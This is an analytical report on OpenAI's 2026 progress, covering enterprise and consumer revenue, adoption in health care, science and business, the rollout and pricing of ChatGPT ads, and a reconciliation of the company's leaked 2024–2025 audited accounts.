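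The most specific medical result OpenAI has publicized comes from Boston Children's Hospital. In September, Friar wrote that AI-assisted research there had helped specialists make more than 40 diagnoses in previously unsolved rare-disease cases. A diagnosis may end years of tests for those families. But Friar did not say how many cases the specialists had reviewed, so the success rate is unclear. Doctors who reopen old rare-disease cases also solve some of them without AI, because medical knowledge has advanced in the meantime. To find out how much the AI added, the hospital would have to compare these results with a similar review done without it.

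Health care, one of Friar's three chosen fields, lagged behind most of the industries OpenAI ranked. OpenAI compared eight industries on four measures of how widely or intensively they used its products, and health care and social assistance came sixth on three measures and seventh on the other. Friar might reasonably call this an opportunity.

### Science

OpenAI released two main products for scientists in early 2026. Prism, released in January, is a free workspace for writing scientific papers with help from OpenAI's models. GPT-Rosalind, the life-science model that Novo Nordisk later adopted, followed in April.

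OpenAI designed Rosalind to bring together published evidence, suggest hypotheses and help with analysis in fields such as biochemistry and genomics. It stressed that scientists would still have to test the results. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. OpenAI was also working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on designing proteins and catalysts.

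OpenAI offered Rosalind only to organizations it had approved, to limit the risk that someone would use the model to help design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the biological data used to train such models. Because OpenAI restricted access, the number of users is a poor measure of Rosalind's success.

It is also too early to judge Rosalind by new medicines. When the model came out, no drug designed entirely by AI had completed phase 3, the last and largest stage of human trials before approval. If a company used Rosalind to choose a drug target in April 2026 and the project took the 10 to 15 years OpenAI estimates, the drug would reach patients between 2036 and 2041. It would be useful early evidence if Rosalind's customers chose better drug candidates or wasted fewer experiments than comparable laboratories.

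Friar wrote in September that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. This was the company's most striking scientific result of the year and strong evidence of what AI can do, but it does not show practical adoption, because customers could not use the model. By OpenAI's definition, the result widened the capability overhang.

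### Business

In January, Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* (2026) interpreted Friar's goal as mainly about selling to companies, which at the time saw Anthropic as the practical choice. In February, OpenAI allied with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to help large companies use its agents. These consulting firms already advise companies on reorganizing their operations and connecting their data, which the finance chiefs at Davos had described as obstacles.

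OpenAI's main products for this work were Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that can gather information from several sources and draft a presentation from it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments between February and the summer, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing, and only fivefold among engineers. OpenAI did not publish the user counts behind these multiples. Legal departments presumably started from a very small base, so engineering may have added far more users despite its slower growth.

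OpenAI's best example of results is the airline Virgin Atlantic. Its engineers used Codex to restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, and its product teams used ChatGPT Work to do weeks of competitor research in hours. However, OpenAI chose the example, and the 30 minutes covers only the restructuring. The airline would still have to test the new code before passengers could benefit from it.

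### Enterprise revenue catches up

Business customers supplied 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, and Friar expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. On August 14 she told shareholders that enterprise revenue had already passed consumer revenue because it had "accelerated much faster than expected", The Next Web reported.

| Date | Enterprise share of revenue | Who said so |
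|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 40 percent | Friar |
| August 14 | more than half | Friar |
| November 4 | more than half | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
| November 10 | half | Friar |

OpenAI's run rate rose 20 percent in July and its enterprise business grew 32 percent, according to 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. If businesses had supplied 40 to 45 percent of the total in June, consumer revenue must have grown by 10 to 12 percent. Enterprise was therefore overtaking a consumer business that was also growing quickly.

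In November Friar said enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third and made up half of the total, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). These two statements are not quite consistent. Half of the third quarter's $10 billion is $5 billion, so businesses would have paid $2.5 billion in the second quarter, or 37 percent of the $6.7 billion OpenAI took in. That is less than their share in January.

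Brockman's "more than half" fits better. If the third-quarter share was 54 percent, the second-quarter share was 40 percent, the same as at the start of the year, and nearly all of the shift would have come after June. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) reports that Brockman described the first half of the year as very difficult, which matches this timing. Friar may also have meant that the enterprise run rate doubled between the end of June and the end of September.

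By either account, OpenAI's enterprise revenue had caught up with its consumer revenue by the end of September 2026. Annualized enterprise revenue rose from about $8.6 billion at the end of 2025 (40 percent of a $21.4 billion run rate) to $25 billion (half of a $50 billion run rate), 2.9 times as much. Consumer revenue nearly doubled over the same nine months.

Some of the new enterprise revenue came from customers who had already adopted another company's AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told employees that people who "went deep on Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent, had received very high bills and started looking for an alternative. A company that moves the same work from Claude Code to Codex adds to OpenAI's revenue and may save money, but the switch doesn't provide the benefit Friar promised, which was to narrow the gap between what AI can do and what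 companies get from it.

### Users, businesses and depth of use

OpenAI's counts of users and businesses rose. Besides its billion weekly users, OpenAI reached 2.5 million businesses in September, Friar wrote. The number of businesses in August was already double that of a year earlier, according to Tarre. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reported that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users by November.

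If enterprise brought in $25 billion a year from 2.5 million businesses, each paid $10,000 on average. The typical business probably paid much less. A ten-person team on the workplace plan, at $25 per person per month, pays $3,000 a year, and a few very large customers can pull up the average.

Payment data from the financial technology company Ramp, which covers more than 70,000 American businesses, provides an outside check. In July nearly 40 percent of these businesses paid OpenAI and almost 44 percent paid Anthropic, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. In May the shares had been 39 and 41 percent. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, but OpenAI's share had hardly changed by July, even though its enterprise business grew 32 percent that month. That growth therefore probably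 came mostly from customers who spent more, or from companies outside Ramp's sample. The sample leans toward technology companies and leaves out many large enterprises, and Ramp did not release the amounts its customers spent.

Other data suggests that existing customers were using OpenAI's products more. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) that the total output of ChatGPT Enterprise grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that had joined by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase, and new ones for the rest.

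Individual users also seem to use ChatGPT more and in more ways over time. Friar wrote that six months after signing up, they send about 50 percent more messages a day than in their first month and have tried about twice as many kinds of task. She did not explain how the study treated people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and leaving them out could raise the average even if nobody used it more. For example, if one person sends two messages a day and another sends six, the average is four. If the first person quits, the average rises 50 percent, to six.

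### Does more use create more value?

The most detailed independent evidence comes from software, where companies adopted AI early and researchers can follow the work from first draft to finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools, including Codex, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

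The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Both had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable, because some of the developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, a newer kind of agent edits code alongside the developer, and the newest agents complete whole tasks alone. Developers who adopted all three produced much more code but not nearly as much finished software:

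| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage, where code (C) and human review (H) matter equally, finished output is:

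(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Raising C to 2.8, to match the increase in commits, raises output only to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. If C is 2.8 and the company also doubles its review effort, output rises to 2.27. On these assumptions, a company that has already bought coding agents would gain more from better reviewing than from more tokens.

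Demirer and colleagues then looked for the new software in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them.

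The findings apply less directly to OpenAI's business customers, because the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use. A tool that saves 50 accountants an hour a week is valuable even if it never appears in an app store. Studies also disagree on how much AI coding tools help. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomized trial from 2025 in which agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent. The tools have improved much since that trial.

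For office work more broadly, OpenAI has mostly relied on users' own reports. In its December 2025 survey, users said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8 to 12.5 percent of an eight-hour day. That would be a large gain if employees put the time into work their company needs. But if they produce more drafts for a manager who has no more time to read them, the company runs into the same bottleneck as the software developers.

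Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of 417 American public companies. They found that adopters had median revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for other companies, and invested more in research. Among adopters, revenue per employee was not meaningfully related to the number of tokens or messages per user.

That last result shows only that companies with higher revenue did not later use ChatGPT more than others. It doesn't show that ChatGPT failed to increase revenue, because the revenue figures came from before the use that the study measured. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, asked why OpenAI had not extended the study to revenue after adoption. She also pointed out that the study was not independent. Three of its five authors worked for OpenAI, and the other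 two were academics working as paid contractors.

OpenAI could answer her question by tracking companies' revenue and costs for a year or two after they adopt ChatGPT, and comparing the results with those of non-adopters that had been similar in size, industry and growth. Comparing adopters with all other companies would be misleading, because it would credit ChatGPT with advantages that large, research-heavy companies already had.

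## 2026: advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, while trying to get businesses to use its models more, OpenAI also began showing ads to the roughly 900 million people who use ChatGPT without paying. By November, annualized ad revenue was about $2 billion, or 4 percent of the company's total.

### Why OpenAI turned to ads

Every question from a free user uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion on inference in the last five months of 2025, or a little over $1 a month for each of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July. A free user must cost less than that, because subscribers and API customers used a large share of the machines. But even 50 cents a month for each of 900 million people would come to $5.4 billion a year.

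OpenAI had already tried limiting free use and persuading people to subscribe, but about 95 percent of users still paid nothing. Advertising brings in money from people who will probably never subscribe.

In May 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort" and said combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). That December Friar told the Financial Times that OpenAI had "no active plans to pursue advertising", according to Briefly's *From hatred to hiring*. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) interpreted OpenAI's later reversal as a sign of financial pressure. The company's cash burn of about $8 billion in 2025 supports her interpretation, though a profitable company with as many free users would probably have considered ads too.

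Friar gave a different reason at Davos on January 21, 2026, five days after OpenAI announced the plan. She said the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to more people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, she said, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's advertising business, made the same case in June, saying in Semafor's *OpenAI's $100 billion ad bet* that ad revenue would "subsidize and grow access to information".

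The terms of the test give this argument some support, because free users who turn ads off get fewer messages a day. However, OpenAI is not obliged to spend the rest of the ad revenue on free users.

### What users see

OpenAI began testing ads on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Plus, Pro and the workplace plans stayed free of ads. Willison (2026) noted in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that OpenAI had first tried Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month. By January 2026, OpenAI had brought the plan to 171 countries.

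The ads appeared below ChatGPT's answer, with a "sponsored" label. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If several advertisers matched, OpenAI would show the most relevant one first.

OpenAI also ruled out ads for users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, and ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Advertisers would learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but would not see anyone's chats. Users could turn off personalization and delete their ad data.

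By late August the system looked more like ordinary online advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns, advertisers paid per click or used bids aimed at a result such as a purchase, so price presumably now helps decide which ad appears. Advertisers could also use a "pixel", code on their website that reports what visitors do there, and "custom audiences". On other platforms, custom audiences let a company aim ads at a list of people, such as its past customers.

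None of this requires OpenAI to hand over anyone's chats. But the company promised guardrails against narrow targeting in February and has not explained how small a custom audience can be. Axios (2026) predicted at the time that OpenAI would probably follow Facebook, which built its advertising business on users' personal data.

### Whether ads affect the answers

In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. In May, Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

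Keeping ads from influencing answers is technically easy, because one system can write the answer and another can choose an ad afterwards. If a user asks which laptop to buy, the model can answer without being given a list of which laptop makers are advertising. Slower influence is harder to rule out. OpenAI earns more when people see and click more ads, and over several years that could affect which features it builds and how it trains its models. It has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust ahead of revenue, but keeping those promises may become expensive.

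In March, after about six weeks of ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users dismissed few ads. In August it described its measures of trust as strong. It gave no figures either time, so outsiders can't judge how large a change in trust would have to be to show up in those measures. Users may also dismiss few ads because they ignore them.

An outsider could test the promise by repeatedly asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions from free and Plus accounts, then counting how often it recommends a company before and after that company starts advertising. No such independent test seems to have been published.

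Anthropic criticized OpenAI over ads in a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the campaign "dishonest", according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. Anthropic gives up little by refusing ads, since most of its revenue comes from businesses. Many people uninstalled ChatGPT in late February, a few weeks after the ads began, but WrittenlyHub links this to a controversy over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

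### Prices, advertisers and countries

OpenAI initially charged advertisers $60 for every thousand times ChatGPT showed an ad, a price known as CPM. Within weeks the CPM had fallen to $25, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. At that price, OpenAI had to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same revenue.

OpenAI plans for ads to make up for the revenue it loses when subscribers downgrade, and the lower ad price makes that harder. An American who moves from the $20 Plus plan to the $8 Go plan pays $12 a month less. To replace that at $60 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show her 200 ads a month. At $25, it would have to show her 480, or 16 a day.

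When an advertiser pays by the click, OpenAI takes on the risk that few people click. At $4 a click, for example, OpenAI earns $20 from a thousand views if five viewers click, but only $4 if one does. This resembles the deals in which customers pay only for completed tasks, except that OpenAI has already paid for the computing behind the conversation.

Advertisers' results have been mixed. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some agencies complained on LinkedIn in August that they weren't seeing performance from ChatGPT ads. Days later OpenAI publicized an online retailer whose ads had brought in three times their cost in sales over 28 days. At that rate, a retailer that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would get back 90 cents per dollar of advertising, a small loss, while one that keeps 50 cents would get back $1.50. The retailer might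 also have made some of those sales without the ads.

OpenAI nevertheless attracted many more advertisers, partly by making ads easier to buy. In May it opened Ads Manager, which lets small companies buy ads without a salesperson. OpenAI had thousands of advertisers by June and tens of thousands by the end of August. In October it was cutting prices again and hiring from Meta, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

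OpenAI expanded the ads abroad at the same time. In late March it announced tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By August 11 it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by August 31 they were available in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes puts the August total at 89 countries. The higher number may include places where OpenAI opened Ads Manager on August 31, among them 31 European markets.

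### From $100 million to Cyber Monday

Reports conflicted on the first revenue figure for ads. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, OpenAI claimed an annualized pace of $100 million in March. In May, Axios cited a Reuters report as suggesting that OpenAI had "banked" more than $100 million in six weeks. Earning $100 million in six weeks would mean a run rate of about $870 million. At the pace eMarketer reported, OpenAI would earn about $11.5 million in that time.

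| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Average sales per day |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | $0.27 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

The August figure was one month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate*. That is about $83 million for the month.

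Friar gave the last two figures at an AI event in San Francisco in early December. She said investors' two main concerns were trust and how OpenAI would make money, and she promoted ads as a way to earn from free users, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). EconoTimes cautioned that the $3 billion pace might reflect a holiday peak.

If the $3 billion extrapolates Cyber Monday alone, as its timing suggests, OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of ads that day, $2.7 million more than on an ordinary day before the holidays. Longer periods give much lower run rates. The table below assumes that the run rate rose evenly from $1 billion to $2 billion in September and October and stayed there in November, apart from the busy days:

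| Period annualized | Only Cyber Monday is busy | Friday to Monday are all busy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| The week ending on Cyber Monday | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| November | $2.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| September to November | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could truthfully report anything from $1.7 billion to $3 billion. November's $2 billion is the most sensible figure to use. The three-month figure understates current sales because it includes September, when the business was much smaller. The one-day figure is too high unless advertisers keep spending as they did on one of the year's biggest shopping days.

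### How much ads matter to OpenAI

OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads supplied 4 percent of it at the earlier pace and 6 percent at the Cyber Monday pace. The lower share is the better estimate. Advertising was "scaling rapidly", as OpenAI told Forlini in December, but another $1 billion is within the rounding of the $50 billion total.

Ad revenue of $2 billion a year is about 19 cents a month for each of 900 million free users. If a free user costs 50 cents a month to serve, ads cover a little over a third of that. Both numbers are rough, because Go subscribers also see ads and many free users don't.

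OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2030 projection is about half of what Meta now earns from ads, Semafor noted, and more than a third of the $280 billion in total revenue that OpenAI was forecasting for that year.

OpenAI will almost certainly miss its 2026 advertising target. Even if annualized ad revenue had been $1 billion from April through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion in December, ads would have brought in only about $1.2 billion. Assuming steady growth between the published figures, the total would be roughly $0.8 billion. eMarketer was comparing a run rate with a full year's revenue when its August headline put the target "within closer reach".

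OpenAI would therefore have to increase its ad revenue at least ninefold in a year to reach $11 billion in 2027, though it had planned on a little more than a fourfold increase. Digiday calculated in August that going from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would require 216 percent annual growth.

The research firm eMarketer expects AI search to take 13.6 percent of American search advertising in 2029, up from 0.7 percent, Axios reported. Google and Microsoft will compete with OpenAI for that money. If a billion people saw ads in ChatGPT in 2030, OpenAI would need $100 from each of them to earn $100 billion that year. At $25 per thousand views, each person would have to see 4,000 ads, or about 11 a day.

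## June 2026: the audited accounts behind the $20 billion

On June 15, 2026, five months after Friar's post, Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. He shared them with the Financial Times, and the newspaper's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* reported that people familiar with the matter had confirmed them. OpenAI declined to comment. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month and would have had to publish accounts like these before selling shares to the public.

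Zitron gave these lines for the two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 times |
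| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion | 2.7 times |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 times |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. At OpenAI, that is mostly the computing used to answer customers, while computing for experiments and training new models falls under research and development. OpenAI spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025, so its loss grew in dollars but shrank relative to revenue. Marketing was the only cost that grew faster than revenue.

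### Reconciling the run rate with the year's revenue

Friar gave the pace of sales at the end of each year, and the accounts give the total for the year in between. If sales grow at a steady percentage rate from a pace of *a* to a pace of *b* within a year, the year's revenue is:

(b − a) / ln(b/a)

The denominator, the natural logarithm of *b*/*a*, is the yearly growth rate with continuous compounding. At every moment, the pace of sales is rising by that rate times its current level. Over a year, the pace therefore rises by the growth rate times the year's revenue, so dividing the rise by the growth rate gives the revenue.

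In 2024 OpenAI's run rate tripled from $2 billion to $6 billion. If it grew by a constant percentage, revenue for the year would be about $3.6 billion, which is the $4 billion increase divided by the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.10). That is less than the $4 billion midpoint of the two run rates because the company would have spent more of the year near its starting pace than near its final one.

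| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate at the start of the year | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Run rate at the end of the year | $6 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Revenue according to the formula | $3.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Revenue in the accounts | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |

The formula's result for 2024 almost exactly matches the accounts. For 2025 the accounts show about $1 billion more than the formula, probably mostly because of timing. If OpenAI based its year-end figure on December's sales, the figure reflects the pace in mid-December, when the average December sale takes place. The formula then covers the year from mid-December to mid-December and misses half a month of growth. At 11 percent growth a month, correcting for this raises the estimate by a little over 5 percent, or about $0.7 billion, to $12.8 billion.

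The remaining $0.3 billion matches Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, which the accounts include and the run rate leaves out. The match is partly luck, because the run rate also leaves out large one-time deals and OpenAI's sales did not grow at a perfectly steady rate.

The accounts give only yearly totals, so they can't directly confirm December's sales, but combined with earlier figures they nearly do. Those figures put OpenAI's revenue at about $6.4 billion by the end of August 2025, which leaves $6.7 billion for the last four months, an average of $1.67 billion a month. That is a run rate of $20 billion, or about $19 billion without any of the Microsoft money. Unless sales stopped growing in the autumn, December's run rate was above Friar's $20 billion.

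The Financial Times' own sales figures fit less well. It reported that OpenAI was generating $2 billion a month at the end of 2025, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. Sales of $1 billion a quarter are a run rate of only $4 billion, well below Friar's $6 billion. The newspaper probably rounded the quarterly figure down a lot. If OpenAI had earned only $1 billion in the last quarter of 2024, it would have averaged $0.9 billion a quarter over the first three, and its sales would hardly have grown that year.

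The revenue figure is more convincing because Zitron, who obtained the leaked accounts, had no reason to make OpenAI's sales look larger. In April he had called $13 billion "very unlikely", and he had used leaked data from Microsoft's cloud to put OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion, as Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* recounts. The accounts contradict him and are consistent with Friar's January claim.

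### Why the net loss was larger than the operating loss

The leak also produced several different losses for the same year, ranging from $8 billion to $60 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that it was "hard to know what to think". Zitron's headline used $38.5 billion, the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which is $17.6 billion more than the operating loss. These are the steps between the two:

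| Step | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | plus $41.55 billion |
| Interest and other items | minus $2.12 billion |
| Net loss | $60.35 billion |
| Part belonging to other owners | minus $21.82 billion |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.53 billion |

The $41.55 billion comes from OpenAI's old corporate form. OpenAI's investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares until the company restructured in October 2025. American accounting rules treat such interests as liabilities, and OpenAI had to revalue them as its valuation rose. Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for an interest and OpenAI's value then doubled. OpenAI would owe $2 billion on paper and record a loss of $1 billion, though it had paid out no cash.

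OpenAI's net loss was therefore large partly because investors valued the company more highly. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge should not recur, since investors now hold ordinary shares. The person put the charge at roughly $30 billion, which is less than the $41.55 billion above. The lower figure may cover only the part that counted toward OpenAI's own $38.5 billion net loss.

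The deduction for other owners is harder to follow. When a company owns only part of a subsidiary, it first includes all of the subsidiary's loss in its accounts, then assigns part of that loss to the other owners. Those owners bear the costs assigned to them, although Zitron described the deduction as removing costs. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI calculated the split, which capefearadvisors counted among the accounting choices behind the headline figure.

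OpenAI made the same kind of deduction in 2024, which reduced its net loss from $8.84 billion to $5.09 billion. Zitron's headline said that losses had increased nearly eightfold, a comparison of $38.5 billion with that $5.09 billion. The operating loss, which excludes both the revaluation and the split between owners, grew 2.4-fold.

### The adjusted loss and the cash burn

The Financial Times' source also gave an adjusted loss of $8 billion for 2025. That figure excludes the revaluation and other non-cash expenses, such as computing credits from Microsoft and staff pay in shares.

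The adjusted loss of $8 billion leaves out almost $13 billion of costs that are included in the $20.9 billion operating loss. About $6 billion of that was pay in shares, according to Epoch AI, so Microsoft's credits and any smaller items came to roughly $7 billion. The adjusted loss is a poor guide to what the business costs to run, because OpenAI used that labor and computing. If it stopped paying staff in shares, they would want more cash, and once its credits run out, it will have to pay cash for the same computing.

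OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $12 billion more than it had told investors to expect that summer, probably because the forecast left out non-cash costs. The forecast was for spending of about $22 billion, sales of $13 billion and a loss of $9 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Actual revenue of $13.07 billion and an adjusted loss of $8 billion, which excludes those costs, imply adjusted spending of about $21 billion, slightly less than forecast. Revenue matched the forecast, though *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) compares it with a lower internal target of $10 billion.

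OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was also about $8 billion. The two figures can differ when a company pays its suppliers late. At the end of the year, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half times its average monthly bill.

| Question | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| How much did OpenAI sell? | revenue of $13.07 billion |
| Did sales cover the cost of running the business? | operating loss of $20.92 billion |
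| How much did the owners lose under accounting rules? | net loss of $60.35 billion, of which $38.53 billion was OpenAI's |
| How quickly was OpenAI using up its money? | cash burn of about $8 billion |

OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, including about $25 billion in cash. That cash would have lasted three years at the 2025 rate of cash burn, but less than seven months at the $45 billion burn that OpenAI later forecast for 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026.

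### Whether OpenAI earns a margin on its customers

Half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which received $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. The accounts divide the payments by purpose:

| Line in the accounts | Paid to Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's total for that line |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | 55 percent |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion | 81 percent |
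| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion | 9 percent |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion | 3 percent |

Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely paid for training models. If so, OpenAI spent much more of its Microsoft budget on future models than on serving customers. Serving twice as many customers takes roughly twice as much computing, but training a model costs the same however many people use it.

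OpenAI's gross profit, which is revenue minus cost of revenue, was $5.57 billion in 2025, or 43 percent of revenue, up from 28 percent in 2024. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argued that this settles whether each new customer brings in more than she costs to serve. If so, enough growth can eventually pay for research, however expensive it is; otherwise, growth only brings bankruptcy closer. Zitron had maintained that OpenAI lost money even on paying customers, and in November 2025 he had said that running the models alone cost two or three times its revenue. That would have been at least $26 billion in 2025, but the whole cost of revenue in the accounts was $7.5 billion.

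Obsolete did not claim that OpenAI was or would become profitable, but its readers raised two objections to the 43 percent figure, one about free users and marketing and the other about training.

### Where OpenAI books the cost of free users

The 43 percent margin accounts for the computing that free users consume only if OpenAI books it in cost of revenue. OpenAI could instead count it as marketing, on the grounds that free use attracts subscribers, which would make the margin look too high. The Information reports that some startups, including the coding company Cursor, classify part of their computing as marketing.

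OpenAI includes free users' computing in its cost of sales by default, according to a passage from The Information quoted in the comments at Obsolete. PitchBook (2026) also counts it there and estimates the cost of 910 million free users at $2.9 billion, or about 27 cents a month each.

Epoch AI came to the opposite conclusion before the leak. Press reports had put OpenAI's 2024 marketing costs at both $300 million and over $1 billion, and Epoch suggested that only the higher figure included free users' computing. The accounts confirm the higher figure, at $1.11 billion, but not Epoch's explanation. Staff pay in shares, for example, could also account for the difference.

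The payments to Microsoft suggest that OpenAI booked computing for free users as cost of revenue rather than marketing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on computing for paying users and $4 billion for free users. Microsoft received most of OpenAI's cost of revenue, so if OpenAI had booked the whole $4 billion as marketing, most of that would probably have gone to Microsoft too. But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $0.53 billion under marketing.

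Still, the two estimates add up to $8.5 billion and cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, so about $1 billion of this computing seems to be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. The 2024 figures have a similar gap. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reported leaked figures from Microsoft's cloud that put OpenAI's inference spending at about $3.2 billion for the last nine months of 2024, more than its cost of revenue for the full year.

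A further complication is that OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, or about $2.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI counts this as a cost of revenue, as companies normally would, only $4.9 billion is left in that line for everything else. That would cover the paying users and very little of the free use. The published lines can't settle the matter, but they do limit how much it could change the margin:

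| What counts as the cost of serving customers | Cost in 2025 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users only | $4.5 billion | 66 percent |
| Cost of revenue in the accounts | $7.5 billion | 43 percent |
| Computing for paying and free users | $8.5 billion | 35 percent |
| Cost of revenue plus another $4 billion for free users | $11.5 billion | 12 percent |
| Cost of revenue plus all sales and marketing | $13.2 billion | −1 percent |

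The last row is the harshest reasonable test because it counts all marketing spending as a cost of serving customers. Even on that measure, OpenAI roughly broke even before research and administration. Obsolete is therefore right that OpenAI was not losing large sums on each customer.

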